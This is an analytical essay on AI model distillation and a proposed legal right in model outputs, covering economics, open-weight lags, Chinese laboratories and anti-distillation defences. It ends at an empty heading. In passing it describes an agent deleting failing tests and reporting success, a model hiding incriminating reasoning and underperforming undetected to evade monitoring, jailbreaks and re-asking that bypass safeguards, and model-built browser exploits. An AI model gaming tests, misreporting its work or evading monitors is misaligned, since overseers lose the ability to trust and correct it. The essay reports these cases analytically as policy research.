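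In practice, a developer rarely considers one model alone. Its staff, data and computers carry over to the next model, and if it skips a generation it may lose its customers to a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves AI. A company that believes this will pay for some training runs that lose money on their own. Uncertainty discourages investment, because a developer has to commit the money before it knows any of these numbers except the approximate cost, and investors expect more than to break even.

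### Distillers as paying customers

The formula leaves out the income a developer earns when a distiller pays for tokens. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) presents an economic model of this. In it, an established developer sells a strong model at a fixed price. A competitor buys answers at that price, trains a weaker model on them and sells it for less. Users differ in how much they value quality, so some stay with the stronger model and others switch.

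The paper compares a competitor that distills with one that gets its training data elsewhere. Distillation can cost the established developer a lot if outside data is more expensive, and even more if that data is worse. But in one numerical example, where the competitor could buy equally good data elsewhere at the same price, the developer earned more when the competitor distilled, because the developer sold it the answers. A developer that blocks distillation may therefore lose a customer and gain little if the competitor can distill from a good open-weight model instead.

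Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillers pay. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that customers who broke its policies or terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for those months was about $33 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. They seem to overestimate distillers' share, because Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has described, would have cost no more than about $57 million at the Sonnet price, and these customers probably also include ordinary users in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Still, Anthropic has warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says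 Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

### What rivals can't copy

How much a developer keeps after imitation depends on why customers chose it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that people buy a service of which the model is only one part. The developer also supplies software that connects the model to a customer's files and tools, computers to run it quickly, and a contract that makes someone liable if things go wrong. Customers build up conversation histories and connections to their own systems, which are tedious to move. A competitor would get none of this by distilling the model's answers or stealing its weights.

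In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and within days had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Investors seem to have thought that the large American laboratories had advantages besides their models. Around the release, shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35.1 and 17.1 per cent, while futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had gone public, fell by 1.8 and 5.0 per cent. Taboga cautions that chip stocks were falling and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating at the same time, and that the futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

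Prices are more direct evidence. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. (Taboga says closed models cost six times as much, but the ratio of these prices is about eight.) The open models performed about 90 per cent as well, so customers were paying much more for slightly better performance, for reliability, or to avoid the trouble of switching.

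That loyalty has since weakened. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. Their traffic still nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because the total grew almost eightfold. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so these figures probably overstate how fast an ordinary business would leave. They also count tokens, not revenue, and a developer can sell more tokens while earning less on each.

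A modest price cut can sharply reduce the margin. If an answer costs 40 cents to provide and sells for a dollar, cutting the price to 70 cents halves the margin even if every customer stays. EconoTimes reports that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was under 4 per cent of the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion. But Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent, so with the same sales and costs, an 11 per cent fall in prices would have eliminated its entire adjusted operating profit. The figures do not show whether the pressure came from distilled models or from OpenAI and Google, which would compete with Anthropic with or without legal protection.

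Anthropic is also more exposed to imitation than Google or Microsoft. Fried notes that nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both invest in it and compete with it. Many of its customers pay by use without a multi-year commitment, while its own contracts for computing power run for years and require minimum payments. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Anthropic probably keeps a smaller share of its margin after imitation than Google does, and a young developer with one good model and no large customer base would keep less than either.

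### How long a lead lasts

New models replace old ones quickly. When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold back finished models to release in response to rivals' launches, though Taboga found no public evidence of this.

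A short commercial life reduces what protection can achieve. If the model in the table lasted six months instead of twelve, it would earn at most $900 million, so even complete protection would not repay the $1 billion. The developer would need a higher monthly margin. At $300 million a month, with a three-month lead and 30 per cent of that margin kept afterwards, it would earn $1,170 million without protection, enough to recover the investment.

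A right against extraction also would not stop rivals from catching up through their own research. Suppose distillers would match the model after three months and OpenAI would match it independently after four. Keeping every distiller out would extend the lead by one month and raise the total in the example from $855 million to $960 million, but the run would still lose money. The developer might keep more than 30 per cent if it faced one rival instead of several, so protection could matter. But the gain depends on how far behind the independent developers are, which varies between skills and from month to month.

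Fedasiuk doubts that distillation explains most of China's recent progress. He says that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method of running many AI agents together. R1 put heavy pressure on prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens in January 2025, when OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview. If Fedasiuk is right, a law against distillation would have left most of that pressure in place.

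Prices for the newest models have not collapsed since. Taboga lists output prices in July 2026 of $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 for Kimi K3. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, so the cost of completing a fixed set of tests is a better comparison. It was $5,631 for Fable 5, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2,437 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also ran at less than half the speed of the other two. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3, completed the tests for $712. Developers can apparently still charge high prices when they take the lead, while customers who don't need the best model have much cheaper choices.

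### Investment without a new right

Companies have invested heavily without any exclusive right in outputs. Tom's Hardware put the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion in 2025. In October, Fortune reported plans to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, the largest offering on record. The $83 price was above the expected range of $70 to $78. Existing contracts commit Anthropic to spending $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within a year, but it did not urgently need the proceeds. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion.

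Investors paid this price nine months after Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of mass distillation, and after it had reported much larger campaigns. They evidently did not expect extraction to make its business worthless. Moonshot spent heavily on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters even though it planned to give up exclusivity by publishing the weights. However, if it saved money by distilling Claude, as the White House alleges, it had less spending to recover.

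These figures do not rule out a benefit from protection. Most of the capital spending pays for data centres, which also run models for customers and host other companies' software, so it is a poor measure of how much the companies spend on training. The four companies also have the strongest distribution and would be among the last to suffer from copying. If a smaller developer decided not to train a model, their totals would not reflect it.

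The growth in investment so far also does not show what would happen if extraction got worse. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported took place in 2026, after companies had made many of their commitments. Investors may have expected better technical defences or new laws. Investment could also have grown faster with protection, just as American databases, which grew without a special right, might have grown more with one. A fair test would compare similar developers with different exposure to copying, and nobody has published one.

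Defending models also costs developers money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training a new model to improve its protection against weight theft. In the example above, each month of delay would cost $150 million if rivals kept to their own timetables. A legal right probably would not reduce this expense by deterring thieves, because stealing weights is already a serious crime and a thief working for a foreign government has little to fear from another civil claim.

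### The cost to developers who build on outputs

Any right strong enough to increase the first developer's income would also make it more expensive to build on its model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small company expects to earn $60 million from a specialised model. If it can buy outputs for $10 million and spends $40 million on the rest of the work, it will make a profit of $10 million. If it has to commission its own examples for $30 million instead, it would lose $10 million, so it won't build the model. The public would then lose a product because of the law, and official figures on frontier investment would not show that loss.

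In the model built by Sen and colleagues, a competitor that distils always trains a model at least as good as it would with other data, and in some cases this leaves users better off overall. A large enough penalty stops distillation, but the established developer can then keep charging monopoly prices. Where distillation is hard to detect, Sen and colleagues favour having the developer distil its own model into a cheaper one to compete for the customers an imitator would otherwise win. This works only if releasing the extra model is cheap enough, but it keeps prices down and needs no new law.

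Their analysis starts after the established developer has trained its model, so it cannot show whether that developer would have trained it, and users gain only if the model exists. The investment argument covers the training runs that protection makes possible but leaves out the products it prevents. That loss can be large. Celera's control over part of the human genome reduced later research and products on those genes by roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

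Leading developers would bear some of this cost too, because they distil one another's models. If no laboratory could learn from its rivals' outputs, each would need to pay for more of its own data, and *F* would rise for all of them. Total spending on training might then rise while the models got no better. A legislature that judged the law by the amount of investment, as the EU did with databases, could mistake this duplicated spending for success.

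Licences could reduce the loss. A developer with an exclusive right could charge a small company more to train on its outputs than for ordinary use. That would be the best result for investment, since the first developer would earn more and the small company could still build its product. But a developer has little reason to license a direct competitor, and Celera's customers struggled to negotiate after they had spent money on research. Fedasiuk warns that models nobody could distil would "artificially protect two or three frontier labs" at the expense of every other developer.

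### What the laboratories learned from others

Critics also object that the companies asking for this right built their models on other people's work. Sokhansanj notes that developers also use customer conversations to improve their models, and thinks it would be wrong to let them stop others from learning in turn.

This is a strong complaint about fairness, but it doesn't by itself refute the claim about incentives, because a company can be inconsistent and still be right that copying discourages investment. The objection is stronger when applied to the formula. Developers could afford to train large models partly because they did not have to buy permission for every text, which kept *F* down. They now want a rule that would raise the same cost for the next developer. If cheap access to existing material encouraged them to invest, they need to explain why it would discourage other developers.

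Developers can answer that a distiller uses outputs to make a direct substitute, whereas a model trained on novels does not usually replace the novels. They can also say that authors can sue for copyright infringement, while developers have no similar claim. Both points have some force. But copyright does not stop a reader from learning an author's facts, methods or general style. A right against training on outputs would stop that kind of learning, which would give developers more control over their models' answers than novelists have over their books.

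Economists who study copyright and AI have found no rule that is best in every case. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews models in which stronger copyright gives creators better incentives and benefits society in some cases, while its overall effect is unclear in others. One proposal for the unclear cases is to allow training but let people harmed by it claim compensation afterwards. The paper also describes work by Yang and Zhang, who found that generous fair use helps when training data is plentiful and does harm when new human writing is scarce. Similarly, free training on model outputs could matter little to investment when several good models can supply them, and more when only one expensive model can.

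Yang and Zhang treat the rules for training data and the rights in AI-generated material as a single problem because each changes the other's effects. A legislature could likewise apply one test to both. If a developer may train on a book without permission unless the result replaces the book in its market, a rival could train on the developer's outputs under the same condition. This would remove most of the unfairness, though it would not satisfy developers that want a complete ban.

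### How far the database precedent applies

When the EU created its database right in 1996, legislators predicted that protection would raise investment, nearly the same prediction AI developers make now. Two decades of evaluations found no lasting increase in European databases. Most database owners told researchers that the right had not influenced their decisions to invest, as one would expect if they kept enough of their profit margin without it. The same reasoning probably applies in part to the large American AI laboratories, which also earn money from things that copying doesn't transfer. Uncertainty about what the database right covered may also have weakened the incentive, and a right in model outputs would raise harder questions about what counts as copying.

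The publishers never named a database they had launched because of the right. Developers could give regulators better evidence, such as a training run they cancelled or cut back because they expected rivals to extract the result. They could also use their accounts to show how quickly the margin on a model falls after a distilled competitor appears, which would give a real value for *s*.

The database precedent is a weaker guide to the scale of the risk. The Horseracing Board spent about £4 million a year on its database, while a single large training run can cost a hundred times as much. High costs do not create a need for protection if revenue is also high, but they do mean that one mistaken expectation about imitators could stop a project. The evaluators also could not rule out that protection had raised investment in databases by a few per cent. A similar increase in spending on frontier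 training would be a large sum, but to justify protection it would have to be worth more than the losses to later developers.

Someone who copies a directory of addresses has the whole product and can sell it the next day, and customers have little reason to care who supplied it. A distiller gets only part of a model's ability, still has to pay for most of the work, and then needs computers and customers. This suggests that AI developers lose less to imitation than directory publishers did, and so need protection less. The speed of copying strengthens the case for protection, however, because a model may be out of date before a slow copier catches up, while a quick one can compete with it for much of its useful life.

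Database publishers sell access to contents they continue to control, whereas AI developers, including Anthropic, normally give customers the outputs along with any rights in them. If Congress gave Anthropic an exclusive right in those outputs, either customers would lose some of their ownership or the right would apply only to third parties, who have usually obtained the outputs from a customer entitled to share them.

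Finally, a right for AI developers would be easier to evaluate than the EU's database right. The European Commission had to rely on a commercial directory because it had no list of protected databases and no figures for what they cost. Only a few companies train frontier models, and those that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts. Anthropic's filing, for example, showed revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If a legislature required developers to report each model's training costs and margins before the right took effect, it could compare them with later figures.

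## Effects on who obtains advanced capabilities

Legal protection that raised developers' income would do so by slowing rivals' efforts to match their models. It would therefore also change which companies, universities and governments have advanced AI, and how soon. An American law would most affect people whom American courts can reach, but the laboratories that developers complain about most are in China.

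### How quickly capabilities spread now

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

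Other measures show wider gaps. Epoch AI reports that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, so the private ones are probably a better guide to the gap a customer would notice.

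The gap in cybersecurity is wider than Raschka's general figure. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the top open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. This was between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GLM-5.2 in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that model four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

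All these figures come from a period when extraction was already going on, and nobody knows how much wider the gaps would be without it. One older case suggests that a short gap doesn't require extraction. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer. Meta had far more computing power than any Chinese laboratory, which is one way to catch up without copying.

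### Developers within reach of the courts

If Congress let developers stop anyone from training a model on their outputs, Anthropic could sue a large American rival such as xAI in federal court. The judge could order xAI to hand over its training records, award damages that xAI could afford to pay, and stop it from selling a model trained on Anthropic's outputs. But the largest laboratories, such as OpenAI and xAI, could license their outputs to each other and continue much as before. A new company without a strong model would have nothing to trade, so it would have to pay for a license or find other data.

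Start-ups would also have trouble knowing whether they were infringing. Many take an open-weight model and train it further on datasets they find online, which often contain model outputs. If the right followed the data from one holder to the next, as the EU database right does, a start-up would have to trace the origin of every dataset it used. Some would probably drop lawful data too, because a lawsuit could cost more than the data was worth.

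Developers would have little reason to sue a university over a small model built for an experiment. They might accept an exception for research, but they would object to letting researchers publish the weights. If a university published the weights of a model it had distilled from Claude, any company could use them commercially. But if the exception forbade publishing weights, other scientists would be unable to check the work.

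Open-model projects could be the easiest to sue. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models along with the weights, so that others can study and repeat its work. A developer could easily search that data for its own models' outputs. A closed laboratory that trained on the same text would keep its data secret, so the developer would need a court order to see it. The Allen Institute could respond by using only teacher models whose licences allow distillation, or by publishing less.

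### Laboratories in China

An American court could also rule against Moonshot, but it would struggle to collect damages or see Moonshot's training records. The court would have more power over American companies that distribute Moonshot's models. CNAS notes that the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the three companies Anthropic accused in February. If the right extended to models trained on protected outputs, a court could order the platforms to stop offering those models.

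That would penalize Moonshot by reducing its sales in a large market, and the threat might deter some distillation. But Moonshot would still have the model, and people elsewhere could still download it. American customers would lose a cheap product that their foreign competitors could still use.

Developers would get stronger protection only if other countries passed similar laws. The United States might persuade allies to do so by offering mutual protection, as it did in the 1984 chip law. The offer would appeal less to China, whose leading laboratories publish many of their weights and so would gain less from a right to stop others from copying them.

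### The allegation about Kimi K3

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, an earlier model, shows how hard it would be to prove a case against such a laboratory. On 22 July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3.

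Moonshot had denied copying the day before. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business for corporate customers, told reporters that K3 improved mainly because of original changes to its design. He said one of these, a new training method, made 20 trillion units of training data as useful as 40 trillion would otherwise have been. The article also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had attacked K3 for reducing the returns on frontier models, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Ball's concession is stronger evidence than Huang's denial because Ball works for a competitor and disliked the release.

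Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios's post. Xian said that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was public by about 9 June, so the interval may have been about five weeks. Even that is very little time to pre-train a model of K3's size, so Fable probably contributed little to K3's basic abilities.

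It is enough time, however, to collect answers for a last round of fine-tuning, the stage where Lambert thinks outputs help most. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, as Anthropic accused it of doing in February. Xian's reply is therefore a good answer to the charge that K3 is a copy of Fable, but not to the charge that Moonshot trained on some of Fable's outputs. A claim under a right in outputs would depend on the second charge, and a court would need Moonshot's own records to decide it.

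Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, after American laboratories had tightened their defences. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, but acknowledges that many people had drawn the opposite conclusion from the previous two months, when Chinese laboratories released no flagship models. Neither inference is strong. Anthropic announced its more effective defences only 11 days before the release, so Moonshot could have gathered its data earlier, and a two-month lull has many possible causes. The delay to GLM-5.5, which a source blamed partly on these defences, is somewhat better evidence that the defences matter.

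### Second-hand distillation

If a Chinese laboratory distils Claude and publishes the resulting weights, anyone can run that model and train another on its answers. A developer who did this would be distilling Claude indirectly, without needing an Anthropic account or breaking Anthropic's terms. Anthropic would have records of the original queries but not of the later training, which would happen on other people's computers.

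Proof would then have to come from the finished models. Fedasiuk reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A hidden pattern or a characteristic turn of phrase could show that a model had learned from text that Claude wrote. It would be much harder to show how the developer got that text. People post Claude's answers online, so a developer that had never queried Claude could pick them up in pre-training. Each new generation of models is also trained on other teacher models' outputs and other data, which should make the pattern fainter.

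Legislators would also have to decide which later developers and users the right covered. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trained an open-weight model on Claude's outputs, a start-up in Texas trained its own model on the outputs of that one, and a hospital now uses the start-up's model to summarise patient records. If the right applied only to the Chinese laboratory, the start-up could avoid it by waiting for the laboratory to release its weights. If it extended to the hospital, it would bind people who had no way of knowing about the extraction. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China note in their November report that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, then build it into products without disclosing its origin. Enforcing the right only against people who knew about the extraction, as trade-secret law does, would protect the hospital, but it would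 probably protect most start-ups too.

A right in outputs could also change which teacher models American companies choose. A start-up that could no longer train on Claude's outputs would look for the best open-weight teacher, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese one is about three months ahead of the best American one. A law meant to protect American laboratories would therefore give American start-ups a reason to train on the outputs of a Chinese model such as Kimi.

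### Prices and concentration

The two House committees reviewed documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, though much of the use was hard to track. Companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the leading American models. The committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

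The savings can be large. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The savings are smaller near the frontier. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 but exactly as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

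Sokhansanj warns that a right in outputs would concentrate the industry. The warning is most persuasive about smaller developers, which can afford outputs but not a frontier training run. It is less persuasive about the market as a whole, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete with one another under any of these laws.

The committees also doubt that the low prices will last. They say Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing, that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. They conclude that Americans are becoming dependent on a supplier that could raise its prices. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights, since the provider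 can't alter or withdraw the copy. A price rise would therefore affect new models more than ones already in use.

Open models compete best in ordinary work. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects them to take a growing share of repetitive automated tasks. But Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks when Epoch AI tried them on its own research and design work. A law that slowed the spread of capabilities would probably raise costs most for businesses that don't need a frontier model and now have a cheap substitute.

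### Safeguards in the student

Slower spread could also be useful, because a student model can gain its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, and also runs filters, monitors its use and bans accounts. The filters and bans operate on the developer's servers, so a distiller can't copy them by collecting answers. Distillers also usually delete refusals from their data, so the student won't learn to refuse unless its own developer trains it to. If that developer then publishes the weights, other people can train the refusals out, which the House committees estimate costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

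Tests of recent Chinese models found weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but all failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but government testers found similar problems in other models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

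None of these tests compared a distilled model with an otherwise identical one that had not learned from a closed teacher, so the weaknesses may come from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's own choices about safety training. Sokhansanj says CAISI should study whether distillation transfers or removes safeguards. If the main cause is that developers do little safety training and then publish the weights, a right in outputs would target the wrong step, because a laboratory could still build a dangerous model entirely from its own data and publish it.

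### Where delay is worth most

The case for slowing the spread is strongest in cybersecurity. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaw and built a web page that could read a visitor's files and steal saved login details. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox. The experiment shows that such attacks are now cheap. The House committees also describe breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, though it is unclear how much the model contributed.

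Delaying attackers' access to advanced models gives defenders time to find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months later. Another few months would probably have let the organisations find and repair more.

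Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This criticism seems right for the newest attack skills, since a hospital's computers may go unpatched for months after someone finds a flaw. It is less true of older skills, which defenders have had time to prepare for.

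Public tests in biology cover what models refuse to discuss more than what they can help someone do. The possible harm is severe enough to make a delay attractive, but there is much less evidence that a student model has the dangerous ability. For everyday programming, translation or customer service, the evidence favours faster spread, because buyers save money, several suppliers compete, and misuse is seldom worse than what people could already do with older models.

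Dangerous and ordinary abilities overlap. OpenAI's experiment suggests that learning from programming and defensive tasks can make a student model better at exploiting software flaws. A right that covered only dangerous answers would miss much of that transfer, while one that covered all answers would also slow ordinary uses, mostly in the countries that enforced it. The Entity List did not stop Zhipu from making GLM-5.3, and the threat of an American lawsuit probably wouldn't have either.

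## Effects on what outsiders can see and test

An American court can do little to a laboratory in Beijing, but an American developer can make its model harder to distil by showing all its customers less. Researchers and customers can then learn less about the model, because they study it much as a distiller does, by sending it requests and examining the answers. A new legal right might lead developers to show more, or it might leave the secrecy in place and also give developers a claim against people who publish what they find.

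### Why outsiders need access

Many customers now use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Its final message may say only that the program now passes, while its reasoning trace may include the decision to delete them. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so problems last longer when customers can’t see the trace. O’Shei gives no figures for how often this happens.

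Traces also reveal less than they used to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over what it writes in its traces than its predecessor, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI still thinks traces are worth reading, since it monitors them in full when its own staff use the model. It runs a similar monitor on customers' tasks that involve tools, so customers depend on OpenAI to notice trouble. But a customer knows its own business better than OpenAI does, and might spot a mistake that doesn't look like misbehaviour, such as an agent misreading which accounts it should close.

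A thorough safety test can look like extraction because it requires many repetitive queries. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Testing 50 kinds of request this way takes 150,000 queries, roughly the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic recognised distillers partly by their huge numbers of repetitive prompts.

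Outside testers normally don't have a network of false accounts, as distillers do, so identity is a better way to tell the two apart than query volume. But identity checks also burden researchers. Anthropic, for example, tightened verification for educational accounts and security-research programmes because people often used them to set up fraudulent accounts.

Some defences could also distort test results. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a method that leaves each account's answers statistically unchanged but makes answers to equivalent questions less varied across accounts. The paper acknowledges that this would harm large academic evaluations run from many accounts, and advises developers to offer such researchers a separate, approved form of access. Researchers who pooled their results without that access would think the model more consistent than it is, but to get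 it they would need permission from the company they were testing.

### Defences without a new right

Anthropic reported in October that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data, but this cut seems to apply to reasoning, not ordinary answers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

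许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test in which a student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Like OpenAI's student experiment, this shows what a developer gains by hiding full traces, but not how much a student model still gains from the summaries.

Measures against extraction have also burdened legitimate developers. Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's conversation history, which forced some developers to update their software. It also runs a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000, so a company that sends a million requests a month could be charged for up to 1,000 that were wrongly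 blocked. Researchers who ask a model to explain its thinking are probably blocked more often.

Anthropic said publicly that it had also given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. At the Sonnet price, even ten trillion output tokens would bring in $150 million, less than half a per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The company pointed out that developers have a reason to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive.

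OpenAI's defences for GPT-6.2 Astra cut successful extraction of reasoning in its own tests from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent, but they have drawbacks too. O'Shei explains that OpenAI now checks the data its models send to other software for leaked reasoning. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system also drops the reasoning that came after it. This could undermine useful experiments in which a researcher changes one message in a recorded conversation and reruns it to see whether the agent behaves differently. The model lacks its original reasoning in the rerun, so the researcher can't tell whether the new message or the missing reasoning caused any difference.

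Both companies measured their own defences, and real distillers may be more inventive than OpenAI's testers. But the reported reductions are very large, and neither company needed a new law to achieve them.

### Whether a right would replace secrecy

Patents show how a legal right can replace secrecy. An inventor has to describe the invention well enough for other specialists to make it, and in return can stop them from making it for about 20 years. Anyone may read the description and learn from it. If developers had a similar right in reasoning traces, they could show the traces to customers and sue anyone who trained on them.

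Trade-secret law currently encourages developers to hide traces, because a developer that showed them to every customer would lose protection for them. An exclusive right that survived publication would remove this reason for secrecy.

Even with a new right, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide its full traces. If it showed them to everyone, MiniMax could read them along with hospitals and other users, and Anthropic would have to rely on courts with little power over MiniMax. Anthropic could already show the traces to selected customers, such as American companies that agree to keep them confidential, without a new right. The right would help mainly if one of those customers leaked the traces and a third party trained a model on them. A developer whose defences defeat 998 attacks out of 1,000 also has little reason to give them up for the chance to sue.

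The EU database right is the closest real example of a right that might have replaced secrecy. Most of the database makers at the 2018 study's workshop told Fisher and colleagues that it was effective, but said they often used it alongside contracts, copyright and technical measures. The workshop was small, and nobody measured whether makers would have restricted access more without the right. The makers' answer is still to be expected, because the right arises automatically, whether or not the maker lets anyone see the data, so a maker gives up nothing by keeping its other protections.

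A legislature could instead make protection depend on disclosure. The renewable five-year right that Fisher and colleagues suggested would have partly done this by guaranteeing users access to deposited copies of old public databases. A similar AI law might protect outputs only if the developer showed customers full traces, or deposited older models with a public body where researchers could test them. Developers would then choose between protection and secrecy, as inventors do. Those with the strongest defences against extraction would probably choose secrecy, and their models are likely to be the ones that most need outside testing.

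### A claim against critics

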